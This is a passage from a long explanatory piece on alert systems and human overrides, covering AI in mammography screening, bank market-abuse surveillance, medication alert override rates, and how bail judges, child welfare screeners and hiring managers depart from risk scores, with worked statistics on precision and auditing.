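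Observational studies have reported large benefits. At 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey, software that updated every 15 minutes alerted rapid response teams to high-risk patients. The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026). *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), a study of 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, linked alerts to a 10.4-percentage-point fall in the combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

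At RWJBarnabas the alert was meant to bring the rapid response team, whereas Gallo and colleagues counted a call to the team as a bad outcome. An alert can prompt a necessary call or prevent an emergency that would have led to one, so the number of calls is a poor measure of whether patients benefited. Deaths are a better measure, but neither study randomly assigned patients to the alerts, so other changes in care or differences between patients may explain part of the benefit.

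### AI behind the radiologist

In breast screening, the software analyses the same mammogram as the radiologist and can mark areas that look suspicious. Further tests, or a cancer that appears later, can then show which of them was right. Three recent studies used the software at different points in the screening process.

Germany's screening programme has two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they meet with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which added software called Vara MG at 12 sites. The software tags some scans as normal before anyone reads them. It also acts as a "safety net". If a radiologist calls a scan normal but the software rates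 it highly suspicious, an alert marks the area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

The study included 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the tool. The safety net was triggered for 3,959 of their scans, and radiologists saw the alert for 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. They overrode the other 1,156 (52%), but the study can't show how many of those overrides were correct, since many of the women would have had no further tests.

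The 204 cancers are an upper limit on what the safety net added, because the second radiologist would have found some of them anyway. After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 5.7 without it. The safety net accounts for at most 0.8 of that difference of 1.0 per 1,000. The rest may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7, or to the way radiologists chose when to use the tool.

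The study's main weakness is that radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the tool. They used it more on easy cases. The software tagged 59.4% of scans as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls, with 44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4. After adjustment, it had slightly fewer, with 37.4 against 38.3. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a comparison where no difference should appear and found a difference of 0.8%, but the margin of error was about 10 points either way.

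More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Finding more cancers is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in deaths would be.

Radiologists also caught some of the software's mistakes. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 scans to a consensus meeting even though the software had tagged them as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. In the comparison group, where radiologists did not see the tags, they found 25 cancers among scans that the software classified as normal, or about 23 per 100,000 such scans, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. The "normal" tag may have made some radiologists less careful, although the numbers of cancers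 are small and the two groups were not alike.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a British study that ran AI software on scans from 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Nobody saw the software's results until the usual process had finished. Two or three people then reviewed each of the 1,345 cases in which two human readers had cleared a woman but the software had flagged her for recall. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration before anyone saw the software's results.

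Only one in 122 of these alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, a far smaller share than in PRAIM. This is to be expected because two people had already found the easier cancers. Reviewing an alert was quick, with 63% of reviews taking 30 seconds or less. Based on the recorded times, all the reviews together took at most about 18 hours, or less than two hours per extra cancer. Total staff time was two or three times as long because two or three people took part. The reviewers recalled four women without cancer for each cancer they found. An alert system with a precision below 1% can be worth having when errors are serious and people can dismiss false alarms quickly.

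The extra check was used in practice, but the savings in staff time were simulated. De Vries and colleagues modelled an arrangement that kept the extra check and let the software replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that a scan was normal. They calculated that this would cut the number of human readings by up to 31% and leave the recall rate about the same. The simulation assumes that people would read scans the same way under the new arrangement.

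The live system also had a large gap in coverage. An old software fault ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so images from 4,992 women never reached the AI. It also could not read another 1,260 scans because of their type. Someone has to check that the software is receiving the cases.

In the NHS arbitration study, software replaced the second reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past scans from 45,602 women at two London centres, so researchers knew who had later developed cancer. Twenty-two human readers, working in pairs, settled disagreements between the software and the first reader. The software had flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. Accepting all the recalls they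 overruled would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each of those 93 women.

Most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early disappeared in arbitration. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds. After arbitration, 8.8% were still flagged, compared with 5.9% when both readers were human. Overall, the two arrangements performed about equally well. Replacing the second reader with the software cut estimated reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, even though more cases needed arbitration.

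The arbitrators sometimes had good reason to overrule correct recalls. Researchers could check where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of them, the software had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there would have found no cancer. For 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. For the remaining 24, it had marked at least one cancer correctly but also marked other areas or missed a second cancer.

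Arbitrators could also compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones, which the software did not analyse. Earlier scans were available for 75% of the 93 women and for about half of all cases that went to arbitration with the software. In GEMINI, too, the most common reason for not recalling a woman was that the area had not changed since her last scan. Software that compared new scans with old ones might avoid many of these false alarms, and readers would then have less reason to dismiss its correct alarms.

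## Surveillance of traders

Banks and brokers have to watch their own traders and clients for market abuse, mainly insider dealing and manipulation. Surveillance systems usually check orders after they have reached the market, and the person who placed the order normally never sees the alert. Unlike a driver camera or a check on a diagnosis, then, these systems usually can't help someone correct a mistake in time. Their value depends on what investigators do with the alerts and how much misconduct the surveillance deters.

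### From an order to a report

Surveillance software takes in every order, change, cancellation and completed trade, along with market prices and news. Emails, chat messages and calls often go to a separate system.

The software then searches the data for suspicious patterns, which compliance staff call alert scenarios. In spoofing, a trader places orders to mislead others and then cancels them. For example, someone who wants to buy at a lower price might place large sell orders, wait for the price to dip, buy, and cancel the sell orders. A spoofing scenario flags a large order on one side of the market, a trade on the other side and a cancellation soon afterwards. An insider-dealing scenario flags people who bought shortly before good news or a jump in the price.

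Someone has to set the time limit for a spoofing alert. TradingBlock, a Chicago broker, missed a customer's spoofing. Its alert worked only if the customer cancelled within seconds of the trade. FINRA (2026), the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, found that this did not work for thinly traded options, where an order can wait for minutes and a spoofer can take longer to cancel.

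An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or escalates it. If the suspicion remains, a British firm sends a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets. The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025) says that FCA staff aim to assess each report within 30 days. They then usually close the case or open a preliminary review. In 2024 the whole process took 80 days on average.

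Some software also corrects trades. TradingBlock had a program that cancelled possible wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. But the firm had no procedure for investigating patterns in those trades, so a customer could keep attempting them.

### When misconduct is rare

Suppose traders place 1,000,000 orders, of which 100 are abusive, and a surveillance system catches 90% of the abusive orders and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the alerts are correct.

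This system is far more accurate than most of the medical software described earlier, but most of its alerts are still false because misconduct is so rare. For half its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one honest order in 11,000. By the precision rule, blocking every flagged order would be worthwhile only if letting an abusive order through were more than 11 times as harmful as blocking an honest one.

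Human review makes much more sense. At ten minutes each, analysts would need about 180 hours to review all 1,090 alerts, which include 90 real cases. They should close most of the alerts, so a high closure rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

### Why nobody can count the missed cases

In the example, the system misses ten abusive orders. A real firm would not know that number, because nobody investigates the 998,910 orders that triggered no alert. Checking a random sample would hardly help, since an analyst would have to examine about 100,000 unflagged orders to find one that was abusive.

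The analyst might not recognise manipulation either. Spoofing depends on the trader's intent, and honest traders also cancel orders all the time. A manipulator can also place the misleading orders through one broker and take the profit through another, so neither broker sees the whole pattern. Even a report to the regulator records only a suspicion, which may never lead to a finding either way.

Firms can partly estimate a surveillance system's sensitivity, the share of abuse it catches. They can feed invented cases of abuse through the system and count how many it flags, though this only tests patterns that somebody has thought of. They can also check whether the system flagged trades that staff reported independently. If trading staff reported 20 suspicious trades without knowing about any alerts, and the system had flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity might be around 60%. That estimate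 assumes that the trades colleagues notice are typical of all abusive trades, which is doubtful.

### What AI adds, and the trouble with fewer false alarms

Machine learning and language models can help detect suspicious behaviour, rank or filter the alerts, and draft case notes. The FCA's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) found banks adding language-processing software to their lexicons, the lists of suspicious words they use to search messages. Some were exploring AI to filter out false alerts.

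Lexicons catch only the terms on their lists, a weakness that language models might fix. Merrill Lynch used a lexicon to look for complaints in customers' survey comments, but the list had been written for consumer banking. FINRA found that the firm often failed to recognise a complaint if the software had not tagged it, which is an example of automation bias.

*ReguSim* (2026) gives some idea of how well language models detect manipulation. It asked models to judge 900 simulated financial records, after replacing any names that might give away a trader's role. The F1 scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which combine precision and sensitivity, were 83.5% for spoofing, 80.0% for churning (trading a client's account too often) and 73.4% for wash trading. Kimi, a Chinese model, found more of the abuse but also raised more false alarms.

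These scores are good, but they don't carry over to a real market, where abuse is much rarer than in a test of 900 records. If half the spoofing records were abusive and the model's precision and sensitivity were equal, a score of 83.5% would mean wrongly flagging about one innocent record in six. At that rate, a million innocent orders would produce about 165,000 false alarms.

The same model could be more useful as a filter on alerts from a simpler system. Suppose it had the same error rates on the 1,090 alerts in the example. It would keep 75 of the 90 correct alerts and 165 of the 1,000 false alarms. The analysts' workload would fall by 78% and precision would rise from 8% to 31%. (This is optimistic, because the false alarms that remain after a first check tend to look more like real abuse.)

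A vendor could truthfully say that this filter removes more than 80% of false alarms. But it would also have removed 15 abusive orders, and the firm would notice only a shorter queue and better alerts. A buyer should therefore ask how many correct alerts the filter removed, and have analysts review a random sample of all the alerts it removed. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain at least one abusive order about 98% of the time. Finding the ten abusive orders that the first system missed would still be impractical.

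The FCA has encouraged this kind of software. In *Composing the future* (2025), Dominic Holland, the FCA's director of market oversight, described the 2024 Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint, where firms tested AI models meant to reduce false alarms and detect complex abuse. He reported "positive collaborations" but gave no figures for false alarms or missed cases. He also said that firms remain responsible for how their models behave. That may be hard for some of them, because 46% of firms in a 2024 survey cited in the FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) said they only partly understood the AI they used.

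Using a language model to draft case notes could make poor reviews harder to spot, even though it looks like the safest use. TradingBlock's staff routinely closed alerts with the same ready-made comment, which made the lack of investigation visible. A language model could write a different, plausible explanation for every alert that nobody had investigated.

### How a silent system can pass for a clean market

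The worst surveillance failures have often had little to do with the quality of the detection method. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter for firms, describes three failures that went unnoticed.

Firm A bought a system to detect insider dealing that raised an alert only if a large price move coincided with news. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the system could not produce any insider-dealing alerts. The problem lasted more than three years, until the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

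Firm B built its own system for corporate bonds. The system was meant to flag trades made shortly before a large price move, but because of a coding mistake it did so only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, no alert appeared unless the firm traded that bond on Wednesday. The mistake made little difference for bonds that the firm traded every day. The system produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA, so the firm believed it was working. Staff found the fault only when someone on the trading side raised a concern and compliance looked for the matching alert.

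Firm C let some clients connect directly to a trading venue. It believed all their orders were reaching its surveillance system through a separate data feed, but they were not, and the firm didn't find out for several years. Its other orders were still producing alerts, which may have given it false comfort.

The FCA had also asked nine investment banks how they tested their software for detecting front running, in which someone trades ahead of a client's order. Most had formal procedures and ran some kind of test every year. About half concentrated on calibration, which means checking whether the thresholds are set correctly. Calibration would probably not have revealed any of the three faults above, because Firm A and Firm C were missing data and Firm B had a mistake in its code. The review covered only one type of abuse at nine banks, so it can't show how common such gaps are.

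A firm that counts only confirmed abuse can't tell a system that has failed from a market without abuse. A working system also produces false alarms, so a lack of them suggests a fault. At the rates in the example, 100,000 legitimate orders should produce about 100 alerts. If a venue with that many orders produces none, the firm should suspect the system. The firm has to count alerts separately for each venue, product and scenario, because Firm B and Firm C would have seen nothing unusual in their totals.

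### The same fault in later cases

Regulators have since penalised several firms for gaps of this kind. The table draws on a case brought by the American futures regulator (CFTC, 2024), on cases from the FCA and FINRA, and on LeapRate's *First Citizens Investor Services Fined by FINRA* (2026). Some of the penalties also cover other failings.

| Firm | What escaped surveillance | Period | Penalty |
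|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Securities | Billions of order messages on one US exchange | 2014 to 2021 | $200 million |
| Dinosaur Merchant Bank | Client trades with an underlying value of about $3.05 billion | From June 2024, with no proper fix until May 2025 | £338,000 |
| First Citizens Investor Services | More than 3.5 million staff emails | March 2019 to May 2026 | $500,000 |
| Outset Global Trading | All options trades | August 2024 to December 2025 | $130,000 |

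J.P. Morgan checked every quarter that some of its data was complete, but it left out data that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that such data came from a "golden source" and needed no testing. It discovered the gap in its surveillance while connecting to a new exchange. According to the CFTC's order, more than 99% of the order messages on the exchange in the table had gone unmonitored. The gap was still open in 2020, when the bank settled an earlier spoofing case with the same regulator. Neither side discussed the gap then because, according to the bank, it did not yet know about the problem.

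Two of the other gaps followed ordinary changes in the business. Dinosaur's new order system led to a sharp rise in trading that the firm's surveillance did not cover. First Citizens had not loaded new employees' mailboxes into its review software, and had also excluded internal emails and searched too narrowly. A firm therefore needs to check its coverage whenever it adds a system, a venue or a member of staff.

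The problem continues. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA warned large banks about failures that had led to undetected monitoring gaps. Enforcement cases cannot show how many firms have such gaps, because they include only detected ones.

### Alerts that nobody investigated

Other firms received alerts but did not investigate them. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* describes Velocity Clearing, an American broker that closed 98% of nearly 150,000 alerts without investigation, about a third of them on the day they appeared. The firm also left one type of alert switched off for three years, and after switching it on, ignored the 10,000 alerts that followed.

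Velocity then bought a new system, which made things worse. It produced about 15.2 million alerts, and more than 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025, according to FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance*. At one minute each, 15.2 million alerts would take one person more than 120 years of full-time work. At times the firm had relied on a single employee to review alerts, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*, and it gave its reviewers no written guidance. A firm that sets alert thresholds without considering how many analysts it has is in effect choosing to leave many alerts unreviewed.

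Someone also has to check the analysts' decisions. FINRA (2026) fined Great Point Capital, another Chicago broker, partly because nobody reviewed its analysts' decisions to close alerts. In a separate case, J.P. Morgan Securities failed to act reasonably on thousands of alerts about the customers of one representative, who was making risky trades with borrowed money. Many of those customers lost heavily when markets fell in March 2020, and the firm has since paid them more than $55 million. Even when most alerts are false, thousands linked to the same person deserve a separate investigation.

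### What the number of reports can show

The FCA received 3,806 suspicious transaction and order reports in 2025. By its figures, 82% concerned insider dealing and 90% concerned shares. Only 25 concerned foreign exchange, although Britain handles 37.8% of the world's currency trading. This is probably partly because the market abuse rules do not cover most ordinary currency trades, but ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions* also describes underreporting in foreign exchange and bonds.

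The total was 16% lower than in 2024, when firms sent 4,527 reports (ACA Group, *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*). Reports of insider dealing fell by 21% (Hickman and Rose, *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs*, 2026). The count alone doesn't show whether there was less insider dealing, firms became better at dismissing false alarms, or they missed more cases.

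More than 70% of British market abuse investigations begin with one of these reports, according to ACA Group. The FCA also searches for abuse itself, using more than 8 billion transaction reports a year, which is how it can catch a firm like Firm A. But this second check also depends on data from firms. The FCA found that Sigma Broking failed to report 56,000 transactions and to identify 97 suspicious trades between 2014 and 2016, which weakened both checks.

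### Does surveillance reduce misconduct or move it?

Surveillance could deter abuse by making traders expect to be caught. In November 2026 the FCA raised its minimum penalty for market abuse to £150,000, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA raises minimum market abuse penalty to £150,000* (2026). How much a larger penalty deters people depends on how likely they think they are to be caught, which neither enforcement cases nor counts of reports measure.

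Traders may also move their conversations to channels the software doesn't monitor. In its 2025 review, the FCA asked 11 banks about staff who had used unapproved channels for work. Eight banks disclosed 178 breaches of their own policies over 12 months, 41% of which involved directors or more senior staff. The other three reported none, which could mean good behaviour or poor detection. The FCA relied on the banks' figures and did not inspect phones.

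Banks now search for "channel hopping", when a conversation moves from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. Two of them also look for staff who use the approved apps much less than their colleagues do, which is sensible because low use can be a sign that they are messaging elsewhere. The check would not help at a firm like Prime Number Capital in New York, where FINRA found that supervisors knew about the unapproved messaging and sometimes joined in.

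This shows that people use unmonitored channels, but not that they do so because of monitoring. Some may find another app more convenient, and the FCA notes that a poor recording service can discourage staff from using it. A breach also does not mean that the message concealed misconduct.

Insiders can also use secret information about one company to trade in another whose price is likely to react, which is called shadow trading. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) tested whether a language model could find such companies by comparing texts about them. The method worked for some deals, but when the banks BB&T and SunTrust merged, the shares of all their peers rose, regardless of how similar they were to the two banks. The results gave no basis for a shorter watchlist in any industry, although the test covered only five deals in each.

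A convincing test of deterrence would need a measure of misconduct that does not come from the surveillance system. For example, if some firms had to start monitoring bond trading a year before others, researchers could compare how often the two groups' clients bought bonds just before good news. They would also have to check those clients' share and option trades, and their accounts with other brokers, to see whether the trading had stopped or only moved elsewhere.

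## Reading override rates

An override rate shows how often people keep their decision after an alert, but not how often they were right to. An alert can be right or wrong, and the person can accept it or override it, so there are four possible results. The table gives these results for two imaginary reviewers who each handle the 1,350 alerts from the earlier 10,000-decision example. The perfect reviewer always tells right alerts from false alarms. The random reviewer overrides 70% of alerts, chosen at random, without reading any.

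| | Person yields | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Alert right | Error corrected (perfect reviewer 400, random reviewer 120) | Error left in place (perfect 0, random 280) |
| Alert wrong | New error (perfect 0, random 285) | Correct decision kept (perfect 950, random 665) |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 70%. The perfect reviewer leaves only the 100 errors that the system never flagged. The random reviewer leaves 280 + 285 + 100 = 665 errors, more than the 500 there would be without the system.

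A target for the override rate can therefore do harm. If a manager told the perfect reviewer to cut the rate to 50%, the reviewer would have to accept 275 false alarms, and total errors would rise from 100 to 375. The best possible override rate equals the share of alerts that are false, which few organisations know.

### Medication alerts

Prescribers override most medication alerts in most hospitals, but the rate varies widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For warnings that two drugs may interact, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*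 (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review, put the rate for these warnings at 79.8%. Neither average reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital. In the 2024 estimate, nearly all the variation between studies came from real differences between them rather than chance.

Estimates of how many overrides are mistakes vary even more. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

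In one outpatient study covered by the 2020 review, about two million medication orders triggered 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts. Reviewers then checked patients' charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of those appropriate. If the sample was typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts. But the reviewers didn't judge the accepted alerts, so the share of all alerts that were right could be anywhere from about 25%, if every accepted alert was wrong, to about 72%, if every one was right.

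The average also hides large differences between types of alert. This table uses the outpatient study's figures, as reported in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
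|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Switch to a drug on the approved list | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers judged nearly all of the allergy overrides to be right and nearly all of the kidney overrides to be wrong.

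Another study supports the finding on allergies. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analysed more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of them for inpatients and 77% for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. Findings on kidney alerts are less consistent. Becker's Hospital Review reports an inpatient study in which only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, compared with 87.5% in an intensive care study in the 2020 review. Because results vary this much, a hospital has to check whether overrides of its own alerts are appropriate.

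The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as the outpatient study. Its reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. The two studies probably drew on the same alerts, since their numbers of interaction alerts and override rates almost match. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, whose overrides one might expect to be appropriate less often. Different criteria are the most likely explanation for the gap. Reviewers within a single study usually agree closely, but this only means that they apply the same criteria in the same way.

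The reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts are also weak evidence. A common reason is that they will monitor the patient. If they do, the alert may have improved care even though the record shows an override. But doctors at one Alabama hospital said they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, to get past an alert they were expecting (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

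Getting people to accept more alerts may not help patients. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of computerised decision support, found moderate evidence that medication checks as a whole reduce errors. The evidence for drug interaction alerts is weaker. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers seven randomised trials and one other study, with 43,413 patients in all. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

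### Measuring alert fatigue

Prescribers should override false alarms, so a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, though hospitals often treat it as proof. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 systematic reviews that reported figures on alerts. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and that definition used only the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found no consistent measure in research on drug interaction alerts.

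Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a heavier workload. If the perfect reviewer in the first table gradually became the random one, the share of appropriate responses would fall from 100% to 58%, while the override rate stayed at 70%. Nobody has yet tested the measure in practice. It also needs a baseline, which a hospital can record for a new alert but not for one that has been running for years.

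Ray and colleagues reason that people who have stopped reading alerts will override all types at similar rates. If the rates differ, people may be misjudging one type, perhaps because its design does not make the danger clear. The remedy would then be to make that alert clearer, while cutting the number of alerts might only remove useful ones.

The override rate at the Alabama hospital is hard to interpret. In 2023 its prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, which looks like dismissal by habit. Masud and colleagues also found that 90% of the alerts concerned a different drug from the one in the patient's allergy record, usually a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. Prescribers may have been dismissing alerts without reading them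 and still have been right most of the time. With one year of data and no baseline, the study can't show whether their responses had got worse.

None of these measures carries over directly to bedside monitor alarms. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) recommends measuring those alarms separately, because they come from sensors and call for different responses.

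### Judges, child welfare screeners and hiring managers

Researchers have also studied officials and managers who can depart from a risk score or test result, and some of these studies compare their choices with later outcomes. These cases are only partly comparable with alerts, because people see the score before they decide. The override rates also measure different things, because a judge gets a recommendation in every case, while a prescriber sees an alert only when the software flags a problem. In the outpatient study, prescribers overrode 52.6% of alerts, but the overridden alerts amounted to only about 4% of all their orders.

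*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

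Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. This kept lenient judges from looking inaccurate merely because they released more people. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they used the near-random assignment of cases and extrapolated from the judges who released almost everyone.

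By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by tossing a coin. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and in similar cases, so they could not have been distinguished by override rate. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

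These results depend on the assumption that judges pursue only the aims the law gives them, although the findings barely changed when Angelova and colleagues tested other aims. They may also depend on the court and the algorithm. In the trial by Ben-Michael and Greiner described earlier, replacing the judge with a risk score would have made decisions less accurate.

Override rates can also change while accuracy stays about the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

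Discretion worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, but a software fault made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the families investigated in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second.

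Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a report if the predicted risk of the child's removal from home was 18 or more. They investigated 57% of the reports that the fault had wrongly put in this category, compared with 66% of all reports in it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners could hear the call, look up the original records and draw on experience from before the tool existed. They may have responded to facts that a score left out, without noticing that the score was wrong. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

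*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not for others. Children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower when the score was available, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The county would have missed this benefit if it had judged the tool by how often workers followed it. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have, but this is less certain because no families had their cases decided by the score alone.

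*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a similar trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Outcomes improved in both trials, but decisions moved closer to the score only in Northampton County.

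*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. An earlier version of the paper measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed, and found that testing increased this by about 15%. Managers who cared more about something else, such as how well people worked, might have had better reasons for their overrides than this measure shows.

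Discretion seems to help when people have relevant information that the score lacks and know how to use it. The screeners had information from the call and the full records. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so most of them had little to add, though a few used the report's extra details well. The hiring managers had presumably met the applicants, but their exceptions still led to worse results.

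### How to audit overrides

An audit should estimate all four cells of the first table, which means sampling accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. The careful reviewer in the earlier example overrides 1,032 alerts and accepts 318. Suppose auditors check 200 of each and find 23 wrong overrides and 24 wrongly accepted alerts. Across all the reviewer's alerts, that implies about 119 errors left in place and 38 new ones, which an audit of overrides alone would miss. The estimate of 119 could be off by about 40 either way, which is precise enough to tell this reviewer from the random one.

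The auditors should choose between the original decision and the alternative using the information available at the time, without knowing which one the person kept or what happened afterwards. In the studies covered by the 2020 review, auditors assessed the reasons prescribers gave for overriding, so they knew what the prescriber had done and could be swayed by a plausible excuse. Two auditors should judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They also need a category for partial compliance, which was the most common response to red alerts in the Kenyan trial.

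Even blind auditors may share a mistaken belief with the people they are checking, so the audit should also track outcomes. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed did this. The best outcome data comes from outside the system, like the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used to check social workers' decisions. Simply comparing patients whose alerts were overridden with those whose alerts were accepted can mislead. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold higher risk of harm from drugs, but doctors may take more risks with patients who are already very ill. Randomly withholding some low-risk alerts gives a fairer comparison.

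Override rates should be broken down by type of alert, because a few types often account for a large share of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 types of interrupting alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies, and found that 11 types accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The clinic used override rates to find alerts that might be faulty, then asked staff what was wrong with them.

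The most frequent alert asked doctors to check a patient's home medicines. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, although nobody had changed the software. A sudden change in an override rate is a good reason to repeat the audit.

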